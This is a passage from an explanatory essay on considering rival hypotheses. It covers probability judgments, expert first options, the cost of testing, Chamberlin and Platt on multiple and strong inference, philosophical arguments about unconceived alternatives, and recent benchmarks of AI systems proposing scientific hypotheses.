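|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, own pace | 55.6 | 51.8 | −3.8 |
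| Percentage, three seconds | 55.8 | 55.4 | −0.4 |
| Unnumbered line, own pace | 59.7 | 61.0 | +1.2 |
| Unnumbered line, three seconds | 57.0 | 61.0 | +4.0 |
| True probability of winning | 53.1 | 48.0 | −5.1 |

Students who had time and gave their estimates as percentages adjusted them in the right direction and by nearly the right amount. Those who answered quickly without numbers became more optimistic as their chances fell. The changes in the other two groups could be due to chance. Percentages probably remind people that the probabilities have to add up to 100%, and time lets them act on this.

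A detective with one strong suspect and four absurd ones may feel surer of the strong suspect than if he were the only one on her list, though she might not write down a higher probability. Charman, Wells and Joy found in 2011 that adding people who looked nothing like the culprit to a line-up could make witnesses more confident in a mistaken identification. In the basketball study, students who explained how a hopeless team might win also raised their estimates of the favourite's chances, even though those estimates were numerical. Plausible alternatives usually lower confidence in the focal hypothesis, so a short list of serious rivals is safer than a longer one padded with duds.

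### When the first option is the best

Skilled people can make worse choices when they consider more options, even sensible ones. Johnson and Raab (2003) showed team handball players videos of attacks, froze the picture, and asked what the player with the ball should do. The players named the first option that came to mind, listed others, and then picked the best. Their first options tended to be better than their later ones, and players who listed more options tended to make worse final choices. Johnson and Raab call the strategy of acting on the first option "take the first".

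A long list may not have caused the worse choices, since a player who doesn't understand the attack may both list more options and choose badly. But there is a simple way in which it could. Suppose that a player's first idea is the best option 60% of the time, her second 25% and her third 10%. If she acts on her first idea, she is right 60% of the time. If she lists three, the best option is on the list 95% of the time, but she still has to pick it. Suppose she recognises the best option with a probability of r when it is on her list, and otherwise picks at random. Her chance of being right is then

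0.95 × [r + (1 − r)/3],

which exceeds 60% only if r is above about 0.45. A player who kept her first idea unless she recognised a better one would not lose accuracy by listing more, although she would lose time, which matters in a handball attack.

The advantage of the first option depends on the kind of experience a person has. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, concluded in 2009 that trustworthy intuition requires an environment with regular patterns and enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. A handball player sees thousands of attacks and finds out within seconds whether a pass worked, so the options that come to mind first are likely to be those that have worked before.

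First ideas should be less reliable where these conditions don't hold. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home often never learns whether her diagnosis was right. An intelligence analyst may face a situation with no close precedent. Even with good feedback, an expert's first idea can fail in an unusual case, as it did for the chess players who kept looking at a familiar checkmate and missed a shorter one. Extra thought also helps strong players with ordinary problems. Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues found in 2012 that both expert and weaker chess players chose better moves after deliberating than their first ideas, whether the problem was easy or hard.

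Choosing a good action also differs from finding a true explanation. Several passes may lead to a goal, so a player loses little by choosing the second-best, but a doctor who treats the second most likely disease may not help the patient at all. The handball result therefore gives skilled people a reason to act on their first idea when time is short and a good enough option will do, but it's weak evidence against looking for other explanations of a puzzling fact.

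### Which hypotheses are worth adding

Thinking of a hypothesis takes seconds, but testing it may be expensive, and the test will sometimes wrongly indicate that it is true. Let p be the probability of the hypothesis, s the chance that the test detects it if it is true, and f the chance of a false alarm if it isn't. Let B be the benefit of finding it, C the cost of the test and F the cost of a false alarm. Testing is worthwhile if

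p × s × B > C + (1 − p) × f × F.

Suppose a doctor considers adding two unlikely diseases to her list for a patient with a persistent headache. The test for each disease costs $50, detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of patients without the disease. Each false alarm leads to $500 of further examinations. Disease X has a probability of 1%, but finding it early is worth $20,000 because treatment prevents permanent damage. Disease Y has a probability of 3%, but finding it is worth only $2,000 because it usually clears up without treatment.

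| Per patient | Disease X (1%) | Disease Y (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of finding it | $180 | $54 |
| Cost of the test | $50 | $50 |
| Expected cost of false alarms | $25 | $24 |
| Net gain from testing | $105 | −$20 |

The doctor should test for X and not for Y, although Y is three times as probable. Testing is worthwhile for X if its probability is above about 0.4%, but for Y only if it is above about 4%. Among 1,000 such patients, the test for X would detect nine of the ten who have the disease and wrongly flag about 50 others, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 15% chance of having X. A doctor who treats a positive result as proof will do harm that the table doesn't include.

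A distorted probability can reverse the decision. If the doctor lists Y among five diseases and her judgment moves halfway from 3% towards an equal share of 20%, she will give Y a probability of 11.5%. At that probability the test for Y looks well worth paying for. Medical students ordered more head scans for the journalist with a headache when the case notes named more serious conditions. Whether the extra scans were a good idea depends on how probable those conditions were and what finding them would achieve, so more testing is not in itself evidence of better judgment.

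The doctor should keep Y in mind even if she doesn't test every patient for it. Suppose she can ask a free question, such as whether the patient has recently changed medication. If 80% of patients with Y would say yes, compared with 20% of the others, a yes raises the probability of Y from 3% to 11%. Testing only the patients who say yes gains an average of $27 for each patient she asks, whereas testing everyone loses $20 per patient. She can ask this question only if Y has occurred to her. Cheap questions therefore make it worthwhile to consider many more hypotheses than anyone could afford to test.

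## Several hypotheses in science, and those nobody has thought of

Scientists usually have more time than doctors or detectives, so they can test more of the hypotheses they think of. Researchers still cite two essays for the view that scientists should do this, one by the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin in 1890 and one by the American biophysicist John Platt in 1964. Philosophers have since asked what a scientist may conclude if nobody has proposed the true hypothesis.

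### Chamberlin's family of hypotheses

Chamberlin's *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* describes how a scientist's explanation becomes a "ruling theory". The scientist explains something too early, applies the explanation to similar cases, and grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child. Without meaning to, he then notices the facts that fit it, overlooks those that don't, and forces the theory and the facts to fit each other.

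A scientist can instead treat the idea as a working hypothesis, which he uses only to decide what to look at next. Chamberlin considered this an improvement, but thought that a scientist could easily become attached to a working hypothesis and turn it into a ruling theory. He therefore recommended proposing every reasonable explanation at the start and developing all of them. He argued that a scientist who has come up with several hypotheses is less likely to favour one.

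Chamberlin gives two further reasons for considering several hypotheses. Each hypothesis suggests its own tests, so a scientist who has several will examine facts he would otherwise ignore. He is also less likely to stop after finding one cause of something that has several. For example, geologists had proposed that the basins of the Great Lakes were old river valleys with blocked outlets, that glaciers had dug them out, and that the Earth's crust had sagged beneath them. Chamberlin thought all three were partly right, and that the question was how much each had contributed.

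More than one of these hypotheses can be true at once, but Bayes' rule and the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses require a list on which only one can be true. To use either method, a geologist would have to list all eight combinations of the three causes as separate hypotheses, and she would still not know how much each cause contributed.

Chamberlin admits that considering several hypotheses at once has drawbacks. Nobody can put several lines of thought into words at the same time, so people who think this way tend to say little. Students also prefer a single, simple explanation, such as that glaciers scooped out the Great Lakes.

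He offered no test of his claim about affection, and later evidence is mixed. Betini, Avgar and Fryxell (2017), in *Why are we not evaluating multiple competing hypotheses in ecology and evolution?*, describe a study by Mitroff, who interviewed 42 senior NASA scientists before the first Moon landing and over the following three and a half years. The scientists their colleagues considered most attached to their theories did not change their views, even against overwhelming evidence. But the colleagues may just have picked out the most stubborn people. Koehler found that people are less confident in their own hypotheses than others are, which points the other way, but his participants had only just thought of their answers and had not spent years defending them.

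### Strong inference

Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing much faster than other fields because their best scientists worked through the same steps every day. They devised alternative hypotheses, designed an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, carried it out cleanly, and repeated the process with the hypotheses that remained.

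Platt's main reason is speed. He regarded any conclusion that doesn't exclude something as insecure, so experiments that exclude nothing waste time. If there are eight hypotheses and each experiment rules out half of those remaining, three experiments will leave one, whereas checking the hypotheses one at a time could take seven.

He also had a social reason, which he took from Chamberlin. If each scientist has a single hypothesis, disproving one means defeating a colleague. Scientists who each consider several can try to disprove them without quarrelling.

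Platt's example from chemistry shows both the method's power and its limit. Chemists wanted to know whether the bonds in the ring-shaped benzene molecule alternate between single and double or are all alike. Attaching two different chemical groups to the ring should produce five compounds if the bonds alternate and three if they are alike. Chemists found three. But in 1872 August Kekulé, who had proposed the ring, suggested that the bonds alternate and keep swapping places, which also predicts three. The experiment had ruled out fixed alternation, but it had not shown that the only other hypothesis chemists had considered was true.

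Platt calls devising hypotheses an intellectual invention and refers readers elsewhere for advice on how to do it. He approvingly quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a conference in 1958 that there were only about five ways proteins could be made, and that a few experiments would distinguish them. This approach works well if the five include the right one. If they don't, the experiments may eliminate all five, which shows that the right one is missing, or they may fail to eliminate a wrong one. As in the 2-4-6 task, trying to refute a hypothesis works only if someone has thought of a rival that suggests the right test.

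### How often scientists test rivals

Two surveys found that most published papers in ecology and evolution don't compare hypotheses. A smaller survey found that comparing them was more common in neuroscience.

| Survey | Papers | Share with rival hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Betini and colleagues | 100 in ecology and evolution, 2001–2011 | 21% |
| Betts and colleagues | 268 in ecology and evolution, 1991–2015 | 6.7% |
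| *Scientific Hypothesis-Testing Strengthens Neuroscience Research* | 52 in one neuroscience journal, 2018 | 38% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the studies counted different things. Betini and colleagues counted papers that tested more than one hypothesis, and only four of these tested hypotheses that excluded each other, as strong inference requires. Betts, Hadley and colleagues (2021), in *When are hypotheses useful in ecology and evolution?*, gave each reader ten minutes to look for several explanations of the same phenomenon in a paper's abstract or introduction. They found no change over 25 years. *Scientific Hypothesis-Testing Strengthens Neuroscience Research* reports that 39 of the 52 papers tested a hypothesis, and 20 of those 39 mentioned at least one alternative. Scientists also discard ideas before they write anything, so a paper with one hypothesis may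 come from a laboratory that considered six.

There is little evidence that testing rival hypotheses leads to better science. Betts and colleagues found that papers with several hypotheses were not cited more and were no more likely to have major grants, but only about 18 papers had more than one, and citations measure attention rather than whether a paper is right. Platt's evidence consists of successes he picked. Molecular biologists also had new techniques and chose simple systems to study, so their progress may have had other causes. Nobody seems to have assigned some laboratories to use strong inference and others not to. In the rule-discovery experiments by Tweney and colleagues, teaching people to work with multiple hypotheses made them worse at the task.

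A computer simulation also raises doubts about Platt's way of choosing experiments. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman simulated groups of scientists who ran experiments, built theories and learned from each other. Those who chose experiments at random developed the most accurate theories, ahead of those who tried to confirm theories, falsify them or settle disagreements between them, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *reassessing the scientific method*. Random choice can do better when all the theories are wrong, because an experiment designed to separate two theories tests only the cases where they disagree, and both may be wrong about the others. But real scientists face far more possible experiments, most of them pointless, and have to pay for each one.

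### A gorilla in the data

Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, argue that someone testing a hypothesis may miss everything else in the data. They gave students invented data on the body mass index (BMI) of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. One group had to consider three hypotheses, for example that women who take more steps have a lower BMI, and then say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded. Anyone who plotted steps against BMI saw a picture of a gorilla waving.

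Nine of the 14 students without hypotheses found the gorilla (64%), compared with five of the 19 with hypotheses (26%). Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to discover it, but that figure is the odds ratio, 4.8. The percentage who found it was about 2.4 times as high among students without a hypothesis.

The result was statistically significant (p = .034), but it depends on few students. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau calculate that the data are about six times as probable if hypotheses make people miss the gorilla as if they have no effect. The figure falls to three if the effect could go in either direction. They find the claim plausible but the evidence modest. The students with hypotheses also had more questions to answer, and could answer them without drawing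 a plot, so they may have missed the gorilla because they were busy. Since their three hypotheses were about different questions, the experiment doesn't test Chamberlin's method, which uses several explanations of the same thing.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, reply that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis. Choosing what to measure or plot involves some expectation about what matters, which they count as an early form of hypothesis. Physicists, for example, detected gravitational waves in 2015 only because they knew from theory what kind of instrument to build. Felin and colleagues also consider the gorilla as irrelevant to a study of health as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist.

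The comparison with the cloud is unconvincing. Real measurements of 1,786 people would not form a picture of a gorilla, so anyone who sees it knows that someone made up the data and that any answer about steps and BMI is worthless. The students who missed the gorilla had not considered the true explanation of their figures, that they were made up.

The rest of the dispute is largely about what counts as a hypothesis. If every vague expectation counts, both groups of students had one, but those who also had three specific questions still found the gorilla less often. Felin and colleagues themselves argue that what people notice depends on what they have been asked. They cite a study in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule, and suggest that the radiologists would have found it if asked to look for something unusual. Yanai and Lercher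 (2021) answered that scientists can test their hypothesis and also look through the same data with an open mind. For someone with a new data set, that means plotting it before testing anything.

### The best of a bad lot

Suppose that scientists follow all this advice and one hypothesis survives. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that its survival is not enough reason to believe it. He was criticising inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

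1. Scientists can compare only the hypotheses that someone has proposed.
2. The comparison shows at most which of these hypotheses is best.
3. The best one is likely to be true only if the truth is likely to be among the hypotheses proposed.
4. Scientists have no independent reason to think that it is.
5. So the fact that a hypothesis is the best available is not enough reason to believe it.

The probability of the leading hypothesis depends on how likely the list of hypotheses is to include the true one. Suppose the evidence gives the leading hypothesis a probability of 95% if one of the hypotheses on the list is true. If the chance that the list includes the true hypothesis is only 40%, the probability of the leading hypothesis is 0.40 × 0.95, or 38%. Better evidence for choosing among the listed hypotheses can raise the 95% but may not change the 40%.

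Most replies challenge the claim that scientists have no reason to trust their lists of hypotheses. One might say that evolution has made people good at thinking of true ones. Van Fraassen answers that evolution favours what helps people survive, which need not include a talent for theories about things nobody can observe.

The philosopher Peter Lipton gave a better reply in 1993. Van Fraassen grants in his argument that scientists can reliably rank the hypotheses they have. They do this using background theories, as a doctor uses physiology to judge which disease fits the symptoms. If those theories were badly wrong, the rankings would be unreliable. Scientists accepted the background theories because they were the best available at the time, so if the rankings are reliable, the truth must often have been among the hypotheses scientists considered then. A critic can avoid this conclusion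 by denying that scientists rank hypotheses reliably, but must then doubt much more of science than van Fraassen set out to question.

Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that the objection is misdirected, because any method of inference gives poor results when it starts from a poor list of hypotheses. On his view, the fault lies in generating the hypotheses, not in choosing the one that explains best. This seems right, but it doesn't make the chosen hypothesis any more probable, so someone who wants to believe that hypothesis still needs a reason to think the list includes the true one.

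### Unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, looked for evidence about such lists in the history of science. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he argues that scientists' most basic theories probably have unconceived alternatives, serious rivals that nobody has yet thought of. In outline, his argument is:

1. Scientists often support their most basic theories by eliminating the rivals, which is reliable only if they have thought of all the serious ones.
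2. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of rivals that fitted the evidence they had about as well, and that later scientists took seriously.
3. Today's scientists are probably no better at thinking of such rivals.
4. So today's basic theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of, and eliminating the known ones doesn't justify believing them.

Stanford's main cases are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin suggested that every part of a parent's body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same inherited material. When his cousin Francis Galton proposed such a theory, Darwin found it hard to follow. August Weismann, a later biologist, did think of inherited material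 passing down the generations. But he assumed that cells become different because each receives only part of it, and did not consider that every cell might keep all of it and use different parts.

Older arguments against believing scientific theories start from the many successful theories that turned out to be false. People often reply that today's theories have passed stricter tests. That reply is weaker against Stanford, because his evidence is about how well scientists think of alternatives, and passing tests doesn't show that they have become better at it.

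Other philosophers reply that science has changed. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that scientific work has grown exponentially, so most of it is recent. If the total doubles every 20 years, three-quarters of it was done in the last 40. Thousands of people now search for hypotheses in fields where Darwin had a few correspondents, and many of today's best theories have survived this growth. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants favour safe projects, so modern scientists may search more narrowly. Having more scientists also helps only if they don't all overlook the same hypotheses.

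His choice of cases is also open to criticism, because he looks closely at a few theorists in one field, which later changed completely. Such cases can show that scientists sometimes miss serious rivals, but not how often, just as a collection of diagnostic errors can't show how often doctors are wrong. The argument is strongest for theories about things nobody can observe directly, and weak for claims like "the heart pumps blood."

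### When a search for rivals finds nothing

Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015) that a failed search for alternatives to a theory is evidence for it. Physicists have defended string theory, which has little direct experimental support, partly on the grounds that nobody has found a good alternative.

The argument assumes that nobody knows how many rivals a theory has, that the theory is more probable the fewer rivals it has, and that a search for rivals is more likely to fail the fewer there are. It also assumes that a failed search is evidence about the theory only because it is evidence about the number of rivals. If these assumptions hold, a failed search must make the theory more probable.

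Suppose that a theory is equally likely to have no undiscovered rivals or four. If it has none, it is certainly true, and if it has four, all five hypotheses are equally probable. The theory then starts at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. Suppose also that scientists have a 30% chance of finding each rival that exists. They would miss all four with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%. If they find none, the probability that there are none rises from 50% to

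0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24) = 81%,

and the probability of the theory rises to 85%. If scientists had only a 5% chance of finding each rival, they would miss all four 81% of the time, and a failed search would raise the theory only to 64%.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on how good the search was, which is hard to know. Even Mehle's professional mechanics, working on familiar machines, missed most of the possible causes. Scientists who lack a concept that a rival theory needs, as Darwin perhaps did, may have almost no chance of finding that theory. Dawid and colleagues accept that a search can fail because the problem is hard, and that the argument alone may provide little support. The argument would be more persuasive in a field where theories without known rivals had usually passed later tests.

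### Probability for hypotheses nobody has thought of

Someone who uses Bayes' rule can prepare for unknown hypotheses by giving the catch-all some probability from the start, as the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970. Alternatively, she can wait until a new hypothesis appears, then give it some probability and lower the probabilities of the old ones so that the ratios between them stay the same. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø described this rule in 2013 and called it reverse Bayesianism.

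Suppose a village well runs dry. A hydrologist thinks the cause is either drought (60%) or pumping by a new farm (40%). She then learns that the neighbouring well is still full, which has a probability of 0.1 if the cause is drought and 0.3 if it is pumping. If the cause were a cracked lining, which she hasn't thought of, the probability would be 0.9. The table shows her beliefs after she takes the neighbouring well into account.

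| What she does | Drought | Pumping | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only drought and pumping | 33% | 67% | – |
| Gives the catch-all 10%, and guesses a likelihood of 0.1 | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Gives the catch-all 10%, and guesses a likelihood of 0.9 | 21% | 43% | 36% |
| Adds a cracked lining at 25%, with the others reduced to 45% and 30% | 12.5% | 25% | 62.5% |

Pumping is twice as probable as drought in every row, but its probability ranges from 67% to 25%. The hydrologist would make different decisions at those two extremes.

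The objection to the catch-all is again that its likelihood can only be a guess, and here that guess alone moves the probability of pumping from 63% to 43%. Reporting only that pumping is twice as probable as drought avoids the guess, but the village can't decide from that whether to take the farm to court. The 10% is also a guess, and probably too low, given how much people underrate what a list leaves out.

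Reverse Bayesianism avoids the unknown likelihood, because the hydrologist can work out what a cracked lining predicts once she has thought of it. But the rule doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get. If the full neighbouring well made her think of a crack, she must also judge how probable she would have considered one beforehand, which hindsight makes hard.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani raised a more basic objection, that the old ratios sometimes have to change. Suppose someone is about to see a British ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She gives heads, tails and "a lion" 50% each, since she thinks tails and a lion are the same event. She then realises that some of these coins have other pictures on the tails side. Heads and tails are still equally likely, but a lion is now less likely than heads. The ratios of heads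 to tails and of heads to a lion can't both stay fixed, so someone using reverse Bayesianism needs to decide which of her old beliefs the new idea leaves unchanged.

### Hypotheses from AI systems

AI systems can now propose scientific hypotheses, but in recent tests they covered only part of the possibilities and made poor use of evidence. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models from 2024 and 2025 puzzles with many correct answers, such as working out which stacks of blocks would look the same from above. The models often gave valid answers but repeated the same few, and the share they found fell as the number of valid answers grew. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) had seven models experiment on simulated organisms to find a hidden fault. In cases where experiments could distinguish the true fault from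 its rivals, 24.1% of the experiments the models chose did so, compared with 19.2% for random choices. The models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those. They interpreted the results well when the researchers stated what each hypothesis predicted, but much less well when they had to work that out themselves. In Zhong, Jiang and colleagues' *Before the Action* (2026), three of 15 models proposed better sets of hypotheses than those taken from experts' own reports, though the judge was another language model. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. Measuring coverage in the block puzzles required a complete list of valid answers, so those puzzles can't show whether a model would think of a hypothesis that nobody has conceived.
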